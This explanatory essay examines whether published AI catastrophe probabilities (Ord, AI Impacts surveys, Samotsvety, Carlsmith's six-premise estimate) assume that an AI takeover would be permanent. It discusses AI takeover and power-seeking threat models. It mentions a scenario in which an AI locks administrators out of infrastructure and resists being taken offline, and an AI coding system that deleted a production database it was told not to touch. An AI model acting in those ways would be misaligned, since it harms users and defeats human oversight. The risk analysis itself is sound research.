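# Do published AI risk figures assume that an AI catastrophe would be permanent?

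## The non-recovery factor and where it sits in a risk figure

People who study advanced artificial intelligence sometimes estimate the probability that it will lead to catastrophe, at 5% for example. Many of these estimates concern a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. They combine the probability of the disaster with the probability that, once it has happened, humanity never regains its long-term prospects. The second probability is the non-recovery factor, and the disaster is the triggering event. Depending on the author, the triggering event may be an AI takeover (AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against human wishes), the death of a tenth of the world's population, or something vaguer.

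### What makes a catastrophe existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for the risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives both this definition and Bostrom's 2012 revision, which refers to premature extinction and still requires permanence. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

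Extinction is the obvious case of a catastrophe without recovery. In *The Precipice*, Ord adds unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form. In an interview with Andy Fitch about the book, he gave an example of each. A disaster could ruin the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, or a totalitarian regime could enslave the whole world with no way for anyone ever to escape. People would go on living in both cases, perhaps in large numbers.

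So the death toll alone doesn't determine whether a catastrophe is existential. Suppose a plague kills nine people in ten, and over the next thousand years the survivors' descendants rebuild farming, cities and science. That would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, because everything humanity could do with the rest of its time would still be open to it. Ord says his topic is "not new dark ages". In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's people and a war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could carry on human history.

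*Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls extinction neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. It gives inescapable global totalitarianism as one example of such a catastrophe without extinction.

Hilary Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if the AI that replaced humanity went on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives. The non-recovery factor doesn't cover that case because it concerns only humanity's own prospects.

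### The two-factor formula

With a triggering event fixed, the probability of existential catastrophe is a product:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(triggering event) × P(no recovery | triggering event)

The vertical bar means "given" and marks a conditional probability, which counts only the cases where the thing after the bar has happened. If floods hit 20 of 100 river villages over a century, and the inhabitants of 5 of those 20 leave and never return, the probability of a flood is 20/100, or 0.2. The probability that the inhabitants leave for good, given a flood, is 5/20, or 0.25, because the 80 villages that did not flood are not counted. Multiplying the two gives 0.05, which matches the 5 villages in 100 that flood and stay empty.

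The product is exact only if every existential catastrophe follows from the triggering event. If people can also abandon a dry village because its well fails, the calculation misses those cases. Real estimates can have the same gap. Ord, as Convergence Analysis quotes him, would count an irrevocable renunciation of further technological progress as an existential catastrophe, and that could happen without anyone dying. An estimate built on "an event that kills 10% of people" leaves out such cases, so its author has to add them separately.

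The size of the factor depends on the choice of triggering event. Here are three ways to arrive at the same final 5%, with invented numbers:

| Triggering event | P(triggering event) | Non-recovery factor | P(existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, permanent AI takeover | 5% | 1.0 | 5% |
| AI takeover, of any duration | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Any large AI disaster | 25% | 0.2 | 5% |

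All three rows can describe one person's beliefs. Out of 100 possible futures, this person expects a large AI disaster in 25. In 10 of those 25, AI takes over, and in 5 of those 10 the takeover is permanent. In the other 15 disasters, AI never gains decisive power and humanity always recovers. If asked whether an AI catastrophe is permanent, this person could honestly answer "certainly", "half the time" or "usually not", depending on whether "catastrophe" means a permanent takeover, any takeover or any large disaster.

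Unlike the 0.5 and the 0.2, the 1.0 in the top row is true by definition, since a permanent takeover is one that humanity does not recover from. Evidence about AI systems and human resistance could raise or lower the 0.5. Using the factor from the wrong row leads to large errors. Multiplying the 25% by 1.0 makes the risk five times too high. Multiplying the 5% by 0.2, on the grounds that humanity usually recovers from disasters, makes it five times too low, because the 5% already excludes every future in which humanity recovers.

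### Three places for the factor

A published figure can include the non-recovery factor in the definition of its outcome or as a separate step, or omit it because the figure covers only the triggering event.

Ord's estimates include the non-recovery factor by definition. His 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, for example, already excludes futures in which humanity recovers. Readers cannot tell from that figure how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or how likely it is to be permanent, since 10% could be 10% × 1.0, 20% × 0.5 or 50% × 0.2. How much this exclusion matters varies by risk. Ord told Lofthouse (2020), in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, that he puts the existential risk from climate change at only 1 in 1,000 for the next century. The article adds that climate change could still kill or displace millions, so his figure leaves out nearly all of the harm.

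Even within the definition, the factor need not be exactly one. Ord counts a collapse that leaves "some remote chance of recovery", and he deliberately keeps the threshold vague. Greaves makes the threshold an explicit parameter. On one family of definitions she examines, an event is an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a fraction α of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the probability-weighted average value of the possible futures. She suggests 90% for α and says 50% would also be reasonable, so two careful authors could both write "existential catastrophe" and require different degrees of permanence. If we assume for simplicity that recovery restores everything and non-recovery leaves nothing, the fraction of expected value lost equals the non-recovery factor. A takeover with a 40% chance of recovery then has a factor of 0.6, so it counts as an existential catastrophe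 at α = 50% but not at α = 90%.

Ord's treatment of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis is the best illustration of a separate step. He puts the chance that the crisis would have escalated to nuclear war with the Soviet Union at 10 to 50%. He warns against reading this as the chance of the end of civilisation, because one still has to combine it with the chance that such a war would have ended humanity or its civilisation, "which is far from certain".

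His other numbers limit how large that further chance can be. He guesses that the whole twentieth century carried about a 1 in 100 risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse. If the crisis alone had a 10% chance of leading to war, the non-recovery factor for that war could be at most 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1. If the chance of war was 50%, the factor could be at most 0.02. These are rough guesses and the quotient is rougher still, but together they imply at least a 90% chance that civilisation would have survived a superpower nuclear war or eventually recovered from it.

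Pandemic researchers have used a far smaller factor. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, assume that a global pandemic arising from a certain kind of research has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". This wording confuses the risk with the catastrophe, but the only plausible reading is that one in ten thousand such pandemics would cause extinction. The triggering event is therefore a global pandemic, and the factor, for extinction alone, is 0.0001. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction more finely, into how a disaster starts, how it grows to global scale and how it reaches everyone. The last stage serves as a non-recovery factor for extinction alone, with a global catastrophe as the triggering event. In the AI literature, Joe Carlsmith's six-step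 estimate also covers permanence in separate steps.

Other figures include no non-recovery factor. In a 2003 book, the cosmologist Martin Rees put the chance of a collapse of civilisation at 1 in 2, three times Ord's 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Ord told Lofthouse that he and Rees were "estimating different things", because Rees meant any collapse, including one after which "things might pick up". From talking to Rees, Ord thought that Rees would put the chance of extinction below 1 in 6. If that is right, and if extinction counts as a collapse, then Rees's probability of extinction given a collapse is under one third. This is second-hand, and it leaves out collapses that people survive but never recover from. Still, it shows how much the probability of a triggering event can differ from the probability of a final outcome.

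### What recovery means, and how long it may take

For this factor, recovery means that humanity regains its long-term prospects, even if its states, population and technology differ from those before the catastrophe. Recovery also doesn't require people to use those prospects well. Convergence Analysis distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well.

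The formula also simplifies recovery by treating it as a yes-or-no matter. After a takeover, humans might win back a share of the world's resources while AI systems kept the rest. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the assumption that futures are either very good or nearly worthless, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves. Convergence Analysis reserves "existential catastrophe" for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential and would classify a smaller permanent loss differently. A forecaster who wants a single factor therefore has to decide how much humanity must win back for it to count as recovery.

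Ord's definition sets no time limit, so a recovery that takes three centuries counts, and so does one that takes ten thousand years. By Ord's figures, people began farming about 10,000 years ago, a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, and the Earth will stay habitable for roughly a billion. If survivors had to start farming again from wild wheat and needed as long as their ancestors did, they would use up only 1% of a typical mammal species' span and 0.001% of the Earth's habitable future. Whether they could manage it depends heavily on what caused the collapse and whether the cause is still around.

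With a horizon that long, nobody living just after a disaster can tell whether it is permanent. Greaves considers a global totalitarian takeover, aided by AI, that looks very likely to last. An observer soon afterwards might well call it an existential catastrophe, but if the term requires the loss to be permanent, the observer cannot be sure it applies. People can also wrongly expect a recovery. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship uses powerful AI to make its rule permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Everyone else rationally hopes to overthrow it within their lifetimes. Their credence in recovery, meaning their degree of belief in it, stays high while the actual chance is close to zero.

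Deadlines can also make permanence harder to judge. Ord applies his hundred-year deadline to the point of no return, so a catastrophe counts if humanity's prospects are lost within the century, even if the consequences arrive later. A survey question about the state of the world in 2100 instead covers conditions at that date. If AI systems took over in 2060, people in 2100 could confirm that the takeover had happened and had lasted forty years, but they couldn't tell whether it would end in 2300 or never end. A takeover that ended in 2300 might not be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition.

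## What each published figure counts as a catastrophe

Two well-known estimates of AI risk cover different outcomes. Toby Ord's 1 in 10 covers only outcomes from which humanity never recovers, while the 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety covers an AI takeover of unspecified duration. Comparing such figures requires first checking the exact wording of each outcome.

### Figures for permanent outcomes

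Ord's figure, published in 2020, is his probability that unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with what humans want, will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He repeated the figure in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, and said that none of his estimates had moved far. The talk still defined existential risk by permanent loss, so the figure still counts only catastrophes from which humanity would never recover.

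Ord rounds his estimates, usually to the nearest factor of 10, so a figure like his can stay the same when the estimated chance of recovery changes. For example, if someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 15% and the chance that humanity would never recover from it at 70%, the chance of a permanent catastrophe is 10.5%. Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the result to 9%, and both results round to 1 in 10.

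The most widely quoted survey figures come from AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact wording of the main risk question, in which researchers estimated how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

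The word "similarly" means that the disempowerment must be as permanent as extinction. A respondent who follows the wording should therefore exclude every future in which humans regain control, such as one where AI rule ends after fifty years, however many people it harms. This outcome still differs slightly from Ord's. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), makes it a separate premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, because the AI systems in charge might create a good future.

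Grace and colleagues gave other randomly chosen respondents different versions of the question. One set a limit of a hundred years, another named human inability to control future AI systems as the cause, and both kept the phrase "similarly permanent". Respondents also estimated the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, three of these four questions had a median of 5% in 2023 and one had 10%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the "extremely bad" question already had a median of 5% in 2016 and 2022. That question doesn't mention permanence, but "long-run" partly implies it, since a disaster that people recovered from in fifty years would hardly be the long-run effect of AI.

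AI Impacts ran its next survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. Across the three versions of the question that mention permanence, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about one in ten of those invited responded, and the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

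So the median doubled in a little over a year while the mean rose by about two points. The survey can't show why, because researchers may have come to think a disaster more likely or harder for humans to reverse, and either change would raise the answer. It also can't explain disagreement within a single round. The middle 90% of answers to the main 2023 question ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). A researcher near the top of that range and one near the bottom might disagree about whether AI systems will ever seize power, whether they could keep it, or both.

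People who repeat these numbers sometimes leave out the condition that the outcome is permanent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, for example, the commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, and calls the outcome "extinction or extreme disempowerment". A reader who sees only that description could reasonably think a temporary loss of power counts.

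Several estimates from 2026 cover only extinction. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate this chance, so he was accepting 10% as plausible more than giving a firm estimate of his own.

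Extinction is permanent because it leaves nobody to recover, so an extinction estimate depends on whether a disaster that kills most people would also kill the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't necessarily cause extinction, because people are spread across the planet and live in different circumstances. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene would fail and why no group would survive and adapt. An estimate of 50% for "we all die" is therefore a much stronger claim than 50% for a disaster that kills most people.

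### Figures for takeovers and other disasters

In forecasts published in 2022, eleven members of Samotsvety estimated the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI. Their combined forecast was 25%, with individual answers ranging from 3% to 91.5%. The five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined gave a combined 14%. The question didn't specify how long the takeover had to last. Most of the forecasters had read Carlsmith's report, which is about permanent disempowerment, and some may have had a permanent takeover in mind. Others may have counted any seizure of power.

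The same eleven people also gave a combined estimate of 38% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. AGI here meant, roughly, AI that changes the economy as much as cheap systems able to replace all human labour would. The two forecasts can't be combined to work out a non-recovery factor for takeovers. The group put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 73%. If the 38% also applied to AGI arriving by that later date, the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be 0.73 × 0.38, or about 28%. Dividing this by the 25% for takeover gives a factor of 1.1, but a probability can't be greater than 1.

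The calculation fails because the existential question covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including ones without a misaligned takeover, and had a different deadline. Finding the actual factor would require asking the forecasters what share of takeovers they expected to be permanent.

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published separate probabilities for AI takeover, for deaths, and for a future that humanity has irreversibly damaged. Listing them separately keeps readers from treating a takeover as the same thing as everyone dying. But as in Samotsvety's case, his number for an irreversibly damaged future can't simply be divided by his number for takeover, because people could damage the future irreversibly without any AI takeover. For example, a human dictatorship could use obedient AI systems to make its rule permanent.

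Christiano's public warnings in 2026 also concern different events. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) quotes his view that, without more robust alignment, people who build superintelligence will "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could die as a result. By November, when he was on OpenAI's board, he was warning of a disaster within six months that "kills very large numbers of people" or of an overthrow of the government, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026). He called the chance "reasonable" but didn't say in that remark whether people could recover. He gave no numerical probability in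 any of the three warnings.

Some expert figures cover far less severe events. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* describes a study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 categories of AI risk. They counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The highest probability, 21.5% by 2030, was for AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities. That is twice the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, but the 21.5% would include a cyberattack that cost $101 billion, which humanity could recover from.

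Many well-known remarks about AI risk give no specific outcome. People in the field use "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", often without defining doom. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Lists of such figures are hard to compare because the people listed may have been answering different questions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes Wikipedia's list as estimates of human extinction, but its own footnote quotes Wikipedia's broader definition, "existentially catastrophic outcomes". The list gives Hinton's figure as 50%. His 10% from September 2026 doesn't show that he became more optimistic, because it refers to extinction within ten years, while the 50% has no defined outcome.

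| Author | Date | Outcome | Figure | Where the non-recovery factor is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020, repeated 2024 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 1 in 10 | In the definition |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | Long-run effect of AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Median 5% | Partly in the wording ("long-run") |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | Absent |
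| Samotsvety | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | In the definition |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 survey | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | In the wording |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | 2024 survey | Extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | In the wording |
| Hinton, in International Business Times | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | In the outcome, which is extinction |
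| Irving | October 2026 | "We all die" because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% | In the outcome, which is extinction |

### Definitions of loss of control

Governments and AI companies write about loss of control more often than takeover, and their definitions differ on permanence too. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two definitions that large groups of experts agreed on. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary.

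The difference affects which incidents count today. An AI coding system recently wiped a company's production database after its users had told it not to change anything. The EU definition, read literally, covers this incident because the users could not reliably direct the system. Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters meant to include such small incidents. The International AI Safety Report's definition doesn't cover it, because the users regained control easily.

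The International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control requires "no clear path" to regaining control, which doesn't rule out recovery. In a scenario that Stix and colleagues take from earlier work, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. The scenario meets the definition because the administrators have no clear way back in, but they eventually pull the systems offline, although the AI resists and recovery is slow. A probability of loss of control on that definition would therefore need to be multiplied by the probability of never recovering before anyone could treat it as a probability of existential catastrophe.

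To bring some order to the term, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sorted loss of control into three degrees:

- **Deviation:** the AI system causes some harm or inconvenience, and people contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control:** the damage is great and containment is difficult, perhaps very costly, but possible.
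- **Strict loss of control:** the harm is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, including engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure. The other four were strict, and all of them ended in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues counted scenarios in the literature and gave no probabilities, so four out of 12 should not be read as a non-recovery factor of one third. They note that extinction scenarios may have passed their filter more easily because the damage is simple to calculate. They also left human disempowerment out of the study because its outcome was too uncertain, so the strict scenarios could not include a world in which people live permanently under AI rule, an outcome AI Impacts' respondents had to include.

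The study also has a problem with how it measures permanence. Stix and colleagues placed each scenario on a graph with one axis for severity and one for persistence, both running from 0 to 100. Persistence was supposed to measure how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But the scenarios contained too little detail for a separate estimate, so Stix and colleagues used the same damage figure, in dollars, for both axes:

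score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A scenario with $550 trillion in damage, the top of the scale, scores 100 for severity and therefore 100 for persistence. One with a hundredth of that damage scores 86 on both. The method can't represent a severe but short disaster, or a permanent one that does modest damage. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence aren't always equivalent, but consider them close enough for these 12 scenarios. Permanence is an assumption in this case, because they inferred it from the size of the damage.

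Their idea of persistence also differs from non-recovery. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up. If doctors halted an engineered pandemic after it had killed half the world's people, they would have interrupted the harm, but rebuilding might still take centuries or never happen. The definition of strict loss of control does refer to recovery, so the persistence axis does not measure what the strict category requires.

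### Whether the figures assume permanence

Critics can fairly say that Stix and colleagues' persistence scores assume permanence. That criticism applies less easily to Ord's 1 in 10 and AI Impacts' medians, which are estimates for permanent outcomes and so can already account for takeovers that fail or end.

Ord does make this kind of allowance for nuclear war, whose existential risk he puts at 1 in 1,000 over the century. In his 2024 talk, he said one reason the book's figure wasn't higher was that, with the arsenals of the time, there was no known scientific route from an all-out war to extinction and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. He clearly thinks nuclear war is much more likely than 1 in 1,000 and expects humanity to survive and recover in almost every case. For AI, he argues that the system itself would prevent recovery. That would put the chance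 that a catastrophe is permanent much closer to one, but we can't tell how close from his 1 in 10 figure alone.

It is harder to tell whether survey respondents assumed permanence. Imagine two researchers who both answer 10%. The first thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover and that humans would regain control half the time. The second thinks there is a 10% chance of a takeover and has never considered that it might end. Only the second assumed permanence, but the survey records the same answer for both.

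Comparing the different versions of AI Impacts' question doesn't help much in judging how likely respondents think recovery is. The "extremely bad" question, which leaves out the word "permanent", had about the same median as the others. Respondents may believe that the worst outcomes nearly always last, or they may have answered the questions from a general sense of how dangerous AI is, without considering the chance of recovery.

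Grace and colleagues found elsewhere in the 2023 survey that wording can affect forecasts far more than it should. Researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but they didn't give the automation of every occupation the same chance until 2116, although the two milestones are very similar. If phrasing alone can move a forecast by decades, a match between two medians is weak evidence about recovery. Also asking the same researchers about severe disempowerment of any duration would be more informative. Dividing each person's answer to the permanent version by their answer to this second question would give their non-recovery factor for disempowerment, provided both questions excluded extinction.

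## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and its two permanence steps

Unlike the survey respondents, Joe Carlsmith showed how he reached his figure. In a report he wrote in April 2021 as an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he broke an estimate of about 5% into six steps and gave a probability for each. The last two steps both bear on permanent loss. He allowed for recovery in the fifth step, though the sixth, at 95%, is easy to mistake for his estimate that humanity would never recover.

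### The six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is about AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and can predict what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith counts such a system as misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

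Each premise concerns the years up to 2070, and each credence after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
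| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for catastrophes that involve power-seeking AI but don't fit every premise, such as one caused by a system built out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to build it.

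In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell whether he came to think recovery less likely. Certainty about premise 1 would raise the original product to just 7.9%, and certainty about premises 1 and 2 together would raise it to 9.9%. So unless the increase came from scenarios outside the premises, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise. If he had changed premise 5 alone, it would have had to go from 40% to at least 78%.

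Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*. In its conclusion, he compares AI development to building "something akin to a second advanced species", which could be much more powerful than humans, who might not be able to control it.

### Recovery belongs to premise 5

Premise 5 requires power-seeking to end up "permanently disempowering" nearly all of humanity. A takeover that people reversed after thirty years would therefore not satisfy premise 5, and premise 6 would not apply. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, also separates the claim that power-seeking leads to permanent human disempowerment from the final claim that permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

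Carlsmith's 40% is conditional on misaligned power-seeking having already caused over $1 trillion of damage. He compares this to about six Hurricane Katrinas and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. The world could thus recover from $1 trillion of damage quite easily if the AI systems responsible were then shut down.

Given that triggering event, the chance of permanent disempowerment is 0.40 and the chance of existential catastrophe is 0.40 × 0.95, or 0.38. Multiplying the 13.5% in the table by 0.38 gives the final 5.1%. Carlsmith therefore didn't assume that a serious AI disaster would be permanent. He thought it more likely than not that humanity would avoid permanent disempowerment even after power-seeking AI had done damage on this scale.

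The 60% chance that premise 5 is false covers two kinds of future. In one, people contain the AI systems before they gain decisive power. In the other, the systems take over and people later regain control. Carlsmith gives no separate probability for either, so we can't tell how likely he thinks recovery is after a completed takeover.

If every permanent disempowerment involves a takeover, then:

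P(permanent | takeover) = 0.40 / P(takeover | damage over $1 trillion)

The table below tries out some values for the unknown probability.

| P(takeover, given the damage) | P(permanent, given takeover) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 40% |

All four rows fit Carlsmith's published credences, so his 40% is compatible both with takeovers that always last and with takeovers that mostly end.

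His reasons for the 40% fit the upper rows better. He points to the very large gap between causing $1 trillion of damage and disempowering everyone, especially if AI capabilities grow slowly, and he thinks the world might start responding effectively after such damage. These are mostly reasons to expect that people would stop the AI systems before they took over. His term "correction" also covers preventing a system from keeping power it has gained, and he briefly considers arrangements in which humans share power with AI systems they can't remove. But he discusses failed takeovers much more than takeovers that end. He may well have assumed that a completed takeover would nearly always last, though the 40% doesn't imply this.

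### What the 95% measures

The disempowerment is already permanent by premise 6, so the remaining question is how much value an AI-run future would have. Carlsmith, loosely following Ord, counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have. He notes that Ord's "humanity" is meant to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, which could include AI systems.

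Carlsmith leaves a 5% chance that premise 6 is false to allow for good futures under AI rule. He mentions several reasons someone might expect such a future. The AI systems might be conscious and have good lives, or their goals might partly match human ones. Sufficiently intelligent agents might also all converge on the same values because those values are right. He doubts this last idea, and gives the example of an AI built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and he sees no reason it would start trying to win or to reduce poverty.

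The non-recovery factor for permanent disempowerment is 1 by definition, and the 95% is an additional judgement about the value of what follows. It therefore doesn't support the claim that humans would have only a 5% chance of regaining power after a takeover. Carlsmith made this judgement fairly lightly, writing of premise 6 that he hasn't "thought about this one very much".

Carlsmith's argument concerns disempowerment that AI systems impose on people. He thinks sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, but he wants humanity to choose it deliberately and with a full understanding of what it is doing.

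### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, 21 of them worked through the premises separately. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could update their answers in a final round in May 2023. The table gives the median in each round.

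| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
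| All six, estimated overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In the final round, the superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. Their disagreement with him on premise 5 affects the result more than their disagreement on premise 6. Changing only premise 5, from his 40% to their 5%, cuts his result from 5.1% to 0.6%, while changing only premise 6, from his 95% to their 40%, cuts it to 2.2%.

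The superforecasters' median on premise 6 is also a poor summary of what they thought. Of the 20 who gave a usable number in the first round, nine answered 95% or more, seven answered 20% or less, and only four were in between. The median of 76.5% fell among those four, so a few changed answers or new participants could move it a long way. Its later drop to 40% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that many people became more optimistic about AI rule. Answers also differed by expertise, with a median of 20% among the superforecasters whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts and 96.5% among the others.

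Premise 6 takes permanent disempowerment for granted, so a literal answer to it can't express any hope of recovery. A forecaster who answers 20% should think that an AI-run future would probably keep most of its value, or should have a very demanding idea of what counts as an existential catastrophe. But some forecasters may have read the question differently. One AI expert answered 0.1% to both premise 5 and premise 6. Taken literally, the second answer means the expert was almost certain that permanently disempowering humanity would not be an existential catastrophe. The answer is at least as likely to reflect doubts about whether the disempowerment would happen or would last.

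Carlsmith regards premise 6 as largely a matter of ethics and philosophy, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Overall, he said the exercise had moved him only somewhat towards their view, because he hadn't found the written arguments very persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on forecasts this far ahead.

The two rounds also show that multiplying medians is a risky way to work out a non-recovery factor. The product of the six medians fell from 0.9% in the first round to 0.2% in the second, while the median of the superforecasters' direct overall estimates rose from 0.3% to 1%. The two can move in opposite directions because the person who gives the median answer to one question usually doesn't give the median answer to the next.

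The factor starting from $1 trillion of damage differs fivefold depending on how it is calculated. Multiplying the final medians for premises 5 and 6 gives 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.02. Dividing the 1% overall estimate by the chance of the damage, which is about 10% based on the product of the first four medians, gives roughly 0.1. By either calculation, the superforecasters were far more confident than Carlsmith that a trillion-dollar AI disaster would leave humanity's prospects intact.

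### The invited reviewers' answers

Twelve other people reviewed the report by invitation, two of them anonymously. Of the ten named reviewers, four were philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. The other six, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, have all worked or written on the risks of advanced AI. The next table covers the nine reviewers who gave clear numbers for both of the last two premises, with Carlsmith for comparison.

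| Reviewer | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | Existential catastrophe, given the damage | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 98% | 0.93 | 65% |
| Lifland | 80% | 95% | 0.76 | 30% |
| Nanda | 64% | 98% | 0.63 | 9% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 70% | 0.63 | 2% |
| Levinstein | 50% | 90% | 0.45 | 12% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 80% | 0.40 | 3.5% |
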